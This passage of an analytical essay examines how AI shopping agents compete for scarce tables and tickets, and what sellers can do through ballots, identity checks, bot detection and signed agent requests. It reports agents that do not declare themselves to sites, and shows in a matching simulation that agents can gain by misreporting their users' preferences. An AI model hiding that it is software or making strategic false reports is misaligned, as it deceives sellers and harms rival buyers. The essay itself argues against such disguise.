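At the start of a round, each seeker learned what a slot was worth to them, a random amount between 50 and 100 points. The scalper decided whether to pay 150 points to enter the market and, if so, what price to charge. Seekers then chose between buying from the scalper and applying directly. Under first come, first served, the scalper could book all four slots before anyone else. Under the batch system, the scalper could submit up to ten million applications, but they went into the same draw as everyone else's. Participants earned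 2 cents a point.

Everyone played each version of the game in two blocks of five rounds. The results below are from the second block, when players had some experience.

| System and demand | Scalpers who entered | Scalpers' average result per round | Seekers' average gain per slot they could have filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served, five seekers | 79% | Profit of 22.8 points | 37 points |
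| First come, first served, three seekers | 47% | Loss | 55 points |
| Batch, five seekers | 20.5% | Loss of 22.7 points | 69 points |
| Batch, three seekers | 7.5% | Loss of 10 points | 74 points |

When slots were scarce, both systems filled about 90% of them. Seekers still gained nearly twice as much under the batch system, mainly because they no longer paid the scalper.

The batch system has one theoretical weakness. A scalper can threaten to flood the draw with false names unless somebody pays, which would leave direct applicants with almost no chance. Some participants tried this. When a scalper entered a batch with five seekers, the scalper submitted ten or more applications 41% of the time. Over the whole experiment, scalpers entered 137 rounds of this kind, sold nothing in 68 of them, and made a profit in only two.

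Real scalpers have more money and patience than students in a laboratory, and no AI agents took part. The conclusion about personal agents is based on how the draw works, which gives fast and slow applications the same chance. The French policy institute IPP (2021) has proposed the same system for foreigners who need appointments at French prefectures.

The American Economic Association notes that the system also suits oversubscribed trains but would work badly at concerts and major matches, where checking everyone's identity is a burden. It would suit Tatkal tickets in India, since passengers already have to show identification on board. If the railway collected requests for half an hour and then drew lots, an agent as slow as Instinct would have the same chance as a passenger who applied immediately.

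### Ballots and duplicate entries

A ballot applies the same idea to tickets and other goods. The seller opens entries for a set period, removes duplicates, draws the winners and charges them, then holds another draw for anything the winners don't take up. More than 1.1 million people entered the ballot for the 2026 London Marathon, which stayed open for a week. Runners can't transfer their places and must collect their race numbers in person with identification, so scalpers can't resell places.

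In the theatre sale with 100 tickets, the 1,000 people buying by hand got nothing when everyone competed at full speed. They could expect 38 tickets between them if all 50 personal agents slowed down. If the theatre instead held a ballot with one entry for each person and each agent's user, and scalpers entered under 60 names, each of the 1,110 entries would have a 9% chance. The people buying by hand could then expect 90 tickets. The theatre's ballot would help them far more than all the agents' makers would by slowing their agents, and it wouldn't require any agent to slow down.

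That result depends on keeping false names out of the ballot. If the scalpers entered 5,000 of them, they could expect 83 of the 100 tickets, leaving only 16 or 17 for the people. A ballot that anyone can flood may serve people worse than a race in which the agents slow down and the bots want only 60 tickets. The false registrations for Raye's show at the Royal Albert Hall were an attempt to flood a ballot in this way.

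FIFA, football's governing body, received more than 500 million ticket requests in the draw for the 2026 World Cup that closed in January, or about 70 for every seat in the tournament. The number of applicants was lower, since one person could request several tickets for several matches. Buyers could resell above face value on FIFA's own marketplace, which gave speculators a reason to enter. Hakimov and colleagues report that scalping also survived the ballot for the 2018 World Cup, and that organisers often promise identity checks but tend not to carry them out. They suggest checking a small random sample of people at the gate and refusing entry to anyone whose name doesn't match the ticket.

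Deposits may be easier to use than identity checks, but refundable ones would do little to deter scalpers. If each entry in the theatre's ballot required a refundable $20, a scalper would have to put down $100,000 to make 5,000 false entries. But if the money came back a week later, the scalper would lose only the interest, about $190 at 10% a year. To deter scalpers with money alone, the seller would have to keep part of each deposit, and honest buyers would lose that money too.

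Odahara (2026), in *Reversing Reserve Logic*, works out how a seller could do this with the least harm to fans when it can't tell how many accounts belong to one person. Buyers post deposits of whatever size they can afford, and only the largest can win. A fan competes against all the other fans, while a bot operator competes against every fan and so has one more rival. For a given winning deposit, the leader is therefore more likely to be a bot operator if the second-largest deposit is very large. Under the best rule of this type, the leader gets the ticket and a refund if the second-largest deposit is small, and the ticket but no refund if it is larger. If it is very large, the leader may get neither. The theory is ingenious, but a theatre would find it hard to explain to a fan why posting the largest deposit had left them with neither a ticket nor a refund.

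### Waiting rooms and invitations

A virtual waiting room with a random order is a quicker kind of ballot. Buyers open the page before the sale, and at the announced time the site gives everyone present a random place in line. Anyone who arrives later joins the back of the line. The Glastonbury festival used this system in November 2024 to sell tickets for 2025, which sold out in 35 minutes.

Reaction time no longer affects a buyer's place in line, although a buyer who clicks quickly after getting in may have a better choice of seats. Buyers still have to be there when the sale opens, but an agent can do this for someone who can't, such as a nurse working on a ward.

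Extra accounts or sessions greatly improve a buyer's odds in a randomly ordered queue. Suppose 1,000 buyers each open one session for a sale of 100 tickets, and the first 100 places in line get one ticket each. Each buyer has a 10% chance of getting one of those places. A buyer who opens ten sessions raises that chance to about 65%. An agent can open ten browsers as easily as one, so the seller has to tie each place to an account, and each account to something harder to duplicate than an email address.

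Purchase by invitation reduces the advantage of speed by basing eligibility on a customer's history. When Nintendo launched the Switch 2 console in 2025, its online store in Japan accepted entries only from people who had subscribed to its online service for at least a year and had played games on the previous console for at least 50 hours by the end of February. Nintendo announced the conditions in April, so nobody could build up the playing time after reading them. About 2.2 million people entered, many more than the company could supply at launch. In the United States, an invitation from Nintendo's store stayed valid for 72 hours, so customers had plenty of time to buy at human speed.

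Invitations put new customers at a disadvantage. A child who has never owned a console can't show 50 hours of play, and a year's subscription costs money. Invitations also suit only sellers who keep long records. A restaurant could invite its regulars, but many restaurants already keep tables for them.

### Named tickets, auctions and cancellation alerts

A named ticket carries the buyer's name, and sometimes a photograph, which staff check at the door. Glastonbury buyers, for example, must register with a photo before buying. Named tickets hurt scalpers, who need to pass tickets on, but they don't slow personal agents, so the fastest agents still win if tickets are sold first come, first served. Names also make it harder for someone who falls ill to give the ticket to a friend, so organisers usually have to take tickets back and resell them. Agents can then race to buy each returned ticket.

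In a sealed-bid auction, each buyer submits one bid by a deadline and the highest bidders win. Speed and extra accounts don't help much, but the outcome depends on how much buyers can pay. Ticketmaster auctioned some concert tickets in the mid-2000s, and the economists Aditya Bhave and Eric Budish found that the auctions roughly doubled performers' revenue from those tickets and nearly eliminated brokers' potential profit from reselling them. The auctions didn't catch on, and most fans in surveys consider them the least fair way to sell scarce tickets.

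An open auction with a fixed end time, like those on eBay, gives fast bidders an advantage. Bidders wait until the last second so that nobody has time to respond, and software does this better than people. Auctioneers can remove this advantage by extending the auction whenever a late bid arrives.

With a notification list, diners name the restaurant and date they want, and the booking site alerts them when a cancellation frees a table, so they don't have to keep checking. Resy's version, Notify, alerts many diners about the same table, and whoever books first gets it. An agent no longer gains by checking more often than people do, but its reaction time matters more. An agent that reads the alert and runs a script can book before most people pick up their phones. Some American Express cardholders also get alerts before other diners, so having money can help too.

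A site can fix this by changing what follows the alert. It could give everyone 15 minutes to reply and draw lots among those who want the table, or offer the table to one person at a time in the order they joined the list. The second method rewards people who sign up early, including those who sign up for everything. Hakimov and colleagues give the example of Stockholm, where the waiting list for rented flats has reached 20 years and parents put their newborns on it.

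| Design | Speed | Constant watching | Number of accounts | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Decisive | Decisive for cancellations | Gets around purchase limits | Buys faster software |
| Ballot without identity checks | No help | No help | Decisive | Pays for false entries |
| Ballot with identity checks | No help | No help | Little help | Little help |
| Randomised waiting room | Helps only in choosing seats | Buyer must be there at the start | Large help | Pays for extra accounts |
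| Purchase by invitation | No help while the invitation lasts | Little help | Helps only if the accounts have a history | Helps if qualifying requires past spending |
| Named tickets, first come, first served | Decisive | Decisive for returned tickets | Little help if staff check names | Buys faster software |
| Sealed-bid auction | No help | No help | Little help | Decisive |
| Alert to everyone on a list | Decisive after the alert | No help | Little help | Helps if some buyers get early alerts |

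Only the ballot with identity checks substantially reduces all of these advantages. It still favours people who hear about the ballot, and an agent can enter its user in dozens of ballots that a person would never have noticed.

### A simulated limited release

Ballots work best when the goods are similar. If the goods differ, the seller might prefer to match each buyer with the one that suits them, and AI agents could help by reporting what their users want. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a simulation of such matching from Aldridge's *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026). Ten shopping agents compete for ten models of headphones, with one unit of each. Each agent turns its user's request into six numbers that represent how much the user cares about features such as battery life and sound quality.

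The mechanism collects all the reports before it allocates anything, so being quick doesn't help. It scores each headphone model on the combination of features on which the models differ most, and scores each agent by how closely its user's wishes follow the same combination. The highest-scoring agent then gets the highest-scoring model, and so on down both lists.

Aldridge counts an outcome as fair if every user does better than they could expect from a random draw. When all ten users had mainstream tastes, the mechanism correctly flagged in advance that this was impossible, since they all favoured the better models and only six models were above average. When Aldridge replaced four of them with users who had unusual tastes, the mechanism achieved 99.1% of the highest possible total satisfaction, but one user still did worse than they could expect from a random draw. Over 100 random markets,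 15.6% of users fell below that benchmark, compared with 50.3% when the headphones were handed out at random.

These results assume that the agents report truthfully, and Aldridge proves that an agent can sometimes gain by misreporting. In the proof, two buyers both prefer the second of two products. The mechanism gives the first buyer the first product because that buyer has the higher score. The first buyer can lower that score by exaggerating how much one feature matters, and so get the second product instead. The lie raises this buyer's satisfaction by about 0.3 points and lowers the other buyer's by about 1.5.

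The same thing can happen in the headphone release. A search through 200,000 possible false reports found one that would have improved the worst-off user's result by 33.6 points. For comparison, the average gain over a random draw in the 100 markets was about 19 points. An agent in a real sale would have to guess what the others had reported, but a capable one might guess well. If agents owe their users every lawful effort, and the seller doesn't forbid false reports, they have a reason to try. Agents would then compete on how cleverly they report instead of on speed.

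The simulation also has as many headphones as users, so nobody goes without. But if 300 parties all want one of ten similar tables, the mechanism has few differences in taste to work with, and whoever misses out would have been better off with a chance in a draw. A draw would still be needed to choose who gets a table, though the mechanism could help divide early and late tables among the winners.

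### Need, delay and the small restaurant

The most serious complaint about ballots is that they ignore how much people want or need the good, and the appointment experiment offers some support for it. The experiment ranked the five seekers by how much they valued a slot, with 1 for the highest. When only two seekers got slots, the winners' average rank was 2.1 under first come, first served and 3.1 under the batch system, which is about what chance would produce. The difference almost vanished in rounds that filled all four slots, where the averages were 2.9 and 3.0. First come, first served favored seekers who valued slots more because they were the ones willing to pay the scalper's price, but seekers as a group were still better off without it. In a race between agents there is no such price, and who wins depends mostly on their software.

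Sellers can also weight a ballot. Hakimov and colleagues suggest giving extra chances to people with urgent needs, or one chance for each period that someone has waited. Without such weights, people can wait a long time to win. If 300 parties enter a ballot for ten tables every Saturday, each party has a 3.3% chance per week and has to enter about 20 times for an even chance of winning at least once. Weights matter most for driving tests and medical appointments.

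Delay matters little for most goods, but diners need to make plans. A party that enters ballots at five restaurants for the same evening may win two tables or none. A booking site could let diners rank the restaurants and times they want, draw the parties in random order, and give each its highest choice still available. This would prevent double wins and need only one draw.

A small restaurant can't easily run a ballot by itself. With 300 entries for a Saturday, somebody has to remove the duplicates, draw ten winners, write to the parties that lost and replace any winners who don't confirm. The potter with 30 bowls a month could manage with a web form and a spreadsheet, but a restaurant would have to do this every night. In practice, the booking site would have to build the ballot, and the restaurant could switch it on for the few evenings that always sell out.

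Some owners won't want to use these designs. Hakimov and colleagues say that restaurants don't necessarily care how their tables are allocated, and may even like to fill them with the diners willing to pay most. First come, first served also costs nothing to run and lets the owner see at once which nights are full.

### Sales in which speed still matters

Sellers who hold ballots often sell their last tickets first come, first served, as FIFA did for the World Cup after its draws. Tickets that fans return for resale at face value also usually go to whoever clicks first, and they appear at unpredictable times, which favours an agent that watches constantly. The seller could draw lots in all these sales, but a draw is more trouble when tickets come back one or two at a time.

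Ballots are harder to use for late cancellations. If a diner cancels a 7 p.m. table at 6 p.m., there may be time for a 15-minute draw among people on a notification list, but there isn't if the diner cancels at 6:40. A table that comes free that late is also the most likely to stay empty, so a fast agent that books it may help the restaurant without depriving another diner.

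## Whether a restrained agent can be told from a disguised one

A restaurant that wants agents to keep to human speed has to know which visitors to its booking page are agents, and booking sites use speed as one clue. An agent that slows down out of courtesy therefore removes some of the evidence that it is software. A scalper bot that slows down to avoid detection does the same, and the two may look identical to the restaurant.

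### Timing as a sign of automation

Software often acts faster or for longer than a person could, so a site can challenge or block visitors who cross some threshold, but people can cross it too. For example, someone whose browser fills in a saved name and address completes a form instantly. People on a shared virtual private network, which sends many users' traffic through the same IP addresses, can also set off the checks, as Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (2026) explains.

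Suppose a booking page has 9,900 human visitors and 100 agents. A timing test catches 90% of agents running at full speed and wrongly flags 1% of people. It flags 90 agents and 99 people, so more than half of those it flags are human. If the agents slow down until the test can't separate them from people, it flags the same 99 people and one agent. To catch the agents again, the site would have to find other clues or wrongly flag many more people.

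Benjamin Barrier, a co-founder of the bot-protection company DataDome, says in LBC's *Bots are destroying one of Britain’s last great institutions* (2026) that sophisticated bots already imitate human behaviour and that sites misclassify real customers as bots. Most virtual waiting rooms check a visitor only once, on entry. Barrier wants sites to keep checking throughout the visit. This would help his company's sales, but it also makes sense, since a single check is weak evidence of how a visitor behaves an hour later.

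Sites have clues other than speed. In September 2026 Amazon distinguished visits by Meta's Muse from those of ordinary shoppers, but it has not explained how, according to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026). Fingerprint sells a tool that identifies Instinct, and the company's sample result gives the match "medium" confidence. Such tools may show which product is visiting, but they can't show why it is slow, because the traffic contains no evidence of the maker's reasons.

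### Keeping to a human pace and pretending to be human

An agent can be slow without being disguised. A useful test is whether its maker would keep a feature if the site already knew the visitor was software. A cap of six checks an hour for a restaurant table passes, because it would still give other diners a better chance of booking it. A feature that only makes the software look like a person fails, because it would no longer have a purpose.

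It is harder to settle whether a slow agent is honest if it never discloses that it is an agent. One argument that it is honest is that acting slowly isn't a statement. An agent that checks a restaurant's page every ten minutes has told the restaurant nothing false, and someone who sends an assistant to a shop doesn't have to announce it at the door either.

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity shows how unclear an implied statement can be. Amazon complains that Perplexity's Comet "covertly poses as a human customer" because it sends sites the same label as Google's Chrome browser. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* replies that browsers have long used one another's names because sites disable features for browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's label includes the names of Mozilla and the software behind Apple's Safari. The label has never reliably identified even the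 browser, and it was not designed to show whether a person or a program is clicking.

That defence weakens once a site has asked agents to identify themselves, as Amazon's conditions require. A maker that knows this and stays silent is relying on Amazon to mistake its agent for a person. The same applies to any page that asks visitors to confirm they are human. Acting slowly doesn't make up for a false answer, and it may make the deception more effective.

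The seller who has never asked falls between those cases. If the restraint is meant to give rival diners a fair chance, they get the same benefit whether or not the agent declares itself. If it is meant to respect the seller, an undeclared agent only partly does so, because a seller who can't see the agents can't tell them to slow down further or to go as fast as they like. Not declaring the agent to this seller isn't lying, but a maker that claims to defer to sellers ought to let them see its agents.

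The reports about Instinct show that it doesn't identify itself more than they show that it imitates people. Fingerprint writes that Instinct is "pretending to be human", but the evidence it gives is that Instinct doesn't sign its traffic or use official connections, and logs in with the user's own details. Instinct also reportedly sent Resy hundreds of requests an hour around the clock, which suggests it wasn't trying to pass for a human diner. When The Verge asked about sites blocking agents, Instinct declined to comment, according to Infobae.

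Meta told users about Muse's browsing, but a notice to users doesn't inform the shop. On launch day, Meta wrote that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity", in a passage on how using the agent can influence the advertisements people see. Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would visit, and that the agent "doesn't identify itself when it browses".

### How an agent signs its requests

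A digital signature is much harder to fake than an agent's stated name, which any other software could copy. The agent's provider creates a pair of linked numbers called keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures, which anyone can check with the public key.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out a common way to do this, known as Web Bot Auth. They work at Cloudflare and Google, and their text is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. A visit to a booking page would go like this:

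1. The provider publishes its public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, its software signs a short text. This contains at least the name of the site, the address of the public key, the times at which the signature starts and expires, and a code for the key used.
3. The booking site reads the address and fetches the public key, or uses a copy it saved earlier.
4. The site checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.
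5. If it matches, the site can log, slow down, admit or block everything that comes from that address.

The site learns that whoever signed the request holds a key published at that address, but Meunier and Major stress that it learns little else. A valid signature does not establish that the operator is honest or that a user authorised the request. A provider can also abandon its address and start again with another. The method doesn't try to prevent this, because it is meant for honest software whose operators want sites to recognise it.

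The minimum signature also covers only the site's name, which is too little for a booking. Anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature on that site until it expires, and the draft recommends an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can limit reuse to a single page by signing the exact page as well. Even then, the signature doesn't cover the contents of a form, such as the date and party size, unless the agent adds a digest, a short code calculated from those contents.

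An unsigned request, however, is not evidence of bad faith. Meunier and Major write that a site can learn nothing about the sender from it, not even whether the sender is automated. Fingerprint's tool labels Instinct "bad", but the company explains that this only means Instinct doesn't declare its identity, and that most of Instinct's users are real customers running errands. A site that blocked everything labeled "bad" would turn those customers away.

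### What Visa's protocol adds

Web Bot Auth identifies the provider. Shops usually also want to know who the customer is, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol adds that information. Visa vets the agent and gives it its own signature key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. When the agent visits a shop, it signs a message that includes its purpose, such as viewing or buying a product. The shop's system rebuilds the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains.

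The agent can also send an identity token, a signed record that Visa issues to identify the consumer. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops that covers both companies' systems, describes the further checks. The shop confirms that the token and the agent's message carry the same one-time code, to make sure nobody copied the token from another visit, and that the same key signed both. It also confirms that the token has not expired and that the expected payment network issued it. The shop can then look up the consumer in its own records. Visa's version may also pass on the consumer's location and a device identifier.

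None of these fields records how often the agent has looked at the page or how long it waited before clicking, so the shop has to measure that itself by counting the requests it receives.

### One diner with several agents

Signatures make it easier for a site to count each provider's requests, but the site may still miss how many are made for one person. Suppose a diner asks Muse, dots and Instinct to watch the same restaurant, and each provider limits itself to six checks an hour. If all three sign their requests, the restaurant sees three restrained providers, even though the diner is getting 18 checks an hour.

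Counting page loads by provider also produces the opposite error. If a site allows each provider ten page loads a minute, and 600 of one provider's users want the same table, each user gets one page load an hour, while the only user of a small rival gets 600.

Identity tokens would let a site count one person's checks across agents, but only if the tokens can be traced to the same person. A diner with cards from two networks could arrive under two identifiers, and Mastercard's guide leaves it to the shop to match them with existing accounts by email address or similar details. That matching would miss a second account in a partner's name. Free restaurant bookings may also involve no card at all, so these protocols suit ticket sales better.

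Mastercard and Google's Verifiable Intent, still at version 0.1, links a consumer's identity, the instructions given to the agent and the resulting transaction in a record that is hard to alter without detection. Such a record could prove that a fan had asked for two tickets. It would be less useful for showing that an agent had kept to a limit on monitoring, because nearly all of the agent's checks end without a transaction.

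### Limits set by the provider and by the site

Unlike any restaurant, an agent's provider can count every check the agent makes for a user, on every site, and it knows whether its agents share what they find. It can also stop the checks at night in the user's time zone. But it can't see the user's other agents, or the user reloading the page by hand.

But outsiders have to take the provider's word for most of this. A similar problem arose when Amazon said that Muse appeared to capture customers' passwords. Meta says it keeps the passwords in a separate virtual computer for each user. Search Engine Journal points out that shoppers can't settle the matter by observing from outside, but an independent audit would. An auditor could also inspect a provider's speed limits. Sellers get no new personal data when the provider enforces the limits, but the auditor might need logs that show who tried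 to book which table.

A site can enforce its own published rate limit without taking anyone's word about the requests it receives. It can count them, time the gap between showing a free table and receiving a click, and refuse any visitor who exceeds the limit. But it can monitor only its own pages, and it can't apply a limit to each user without knowing which requests come from the same user.

People can normally look at a restaurant's free tables without giving a name, but a per-person limit on looking would reduce their privacy, because it means identifying everyone who looks. Meunier and Major deliberately avoid this in Web Bot Auth, whose keys must not be tied to an individual, so that sites can't use them to track people. Identity tokens are tied to individuals, and Mastercard's guide lists tracking across shops as a risk. Its remedy is a rule that shops should use the identifiers only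 for their intended purpose, which the technology doesn't enforce.

Ordinary customer accounts are a simpler solution where diners already log in. A restaurant site could show its hardest-to-book tables only to logged-in diners and give each account one allowance of availability checks, however many agents share it. Walmart has announced a similar system, though it limits spending rather than checks. Its Agent Profiles let a customer register each assistant separately within one account and either approve every purchase or set a spending limit, such as $50 or $200, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*.

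If an allowance applies equally to people and software, software also gains nothing by posing as a person. Suppose every account may load a page 960 times a day, as often as the most devoted human diner. If Instinct kept up its reported 200 requests an hour all day, this limit would cut them by four-fifths. The site would need to know which accounts software was using only if it wanted a stricter limit for agents that would annoy people, such as six checks an hour. Duplicate accounts would remain a problem under either limit.

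### The penalty for declaring

Providers can object to signing anything because sites can block an agent more easily once they know its name. Amazon's robots.txt file supports this objection. On September 22 it disallowed 99 named agents from the whole site, including Google's declared shopping agent. Muse had no published name, so the file could not list it.

Crawlers, programs that collect web pages in bulk, are also refused more often when they identify themselves. HasData's *AI Crawler Block Index* (2026) requested pages from publishers' sites from one internet address, identifying itself either as an ordinary browser or as GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler. The sites served the page 83.8% of the time to the browser and 54.2% of the time to GPTBot, so a visitor that called itself GPTBot was almost three times as likely not to get the page. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that 12.7%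 of 11,100 sites refused AI crawlers by name and 1.8% explicitly allowed them. Both companies work in web scraping, and publishers protecting their articles have different motives from restaurants trying to fill tables, so these figures can't show how large the penalty would be for a purchasing agent.

They also mix deliberate refusals with careless ones. In Zyte's survey, another 27.2% of sites blocked all bots without mentioning AI. Engadget reports that since September 15, new sites using Cloudflare have blocked agents by default on pages with ads, although owners can change the setting. Such a default is poor evidence of what an owner thinks about a customer's agent.

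However, agents that do not declare themselves have not avoided blocks for long. Amazon blocked Muse, which had not declared itself, 12 days after its launch. On eBay, Muse lost access to listings it had been collecting for a user for weeks. Access was still inconsistent on November 12, and eBay did not explain why, according to The Paypers' *eBay limits third-party AI agent access* (2026). Infobae describes users of Muse, Grok, dots and Instinct whose agents stopped working on sites such as Amtrak's.

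Some sellers reward openness. Walmart has built a direct connection through which ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse can shop, and can block agents that break its rules, according to CNA's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. Resy admits Claude and ChatGPT through approved connections. Yet some Muse users had trouble paying at Walmart even after Meta's agreement with the company, because checks meant for other bots stopped the agent. The property site Zillow has also acknowledged that its defences sometimes catch agents it permits. Signatures could help by giving sites a reliable way to exempt the agents they want.

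Even if declaring itself gets an agent penalized, disguising itself is still dishonest. If a restaurant refuses a declared agent, the agent should accept that and tell its user to book by hand. If the block looks accidental, the provider can ask the restaurant to lift it. But restaurants that want agents to declare themselves also have to give them a reason to. Suppose an undeclared agent would get a table 20% of the time if nobody stopped it, and the site catches half of all such agents, leaving its user with a 10% chance. If the site blocks every declared agent, a provider that declares its agent by signing its requests cuts that chance to zero. If the site lets declared agents compete at a human pace and each has a 12% chance, signing is the better choice, even before the user considers the risk of losing an account.
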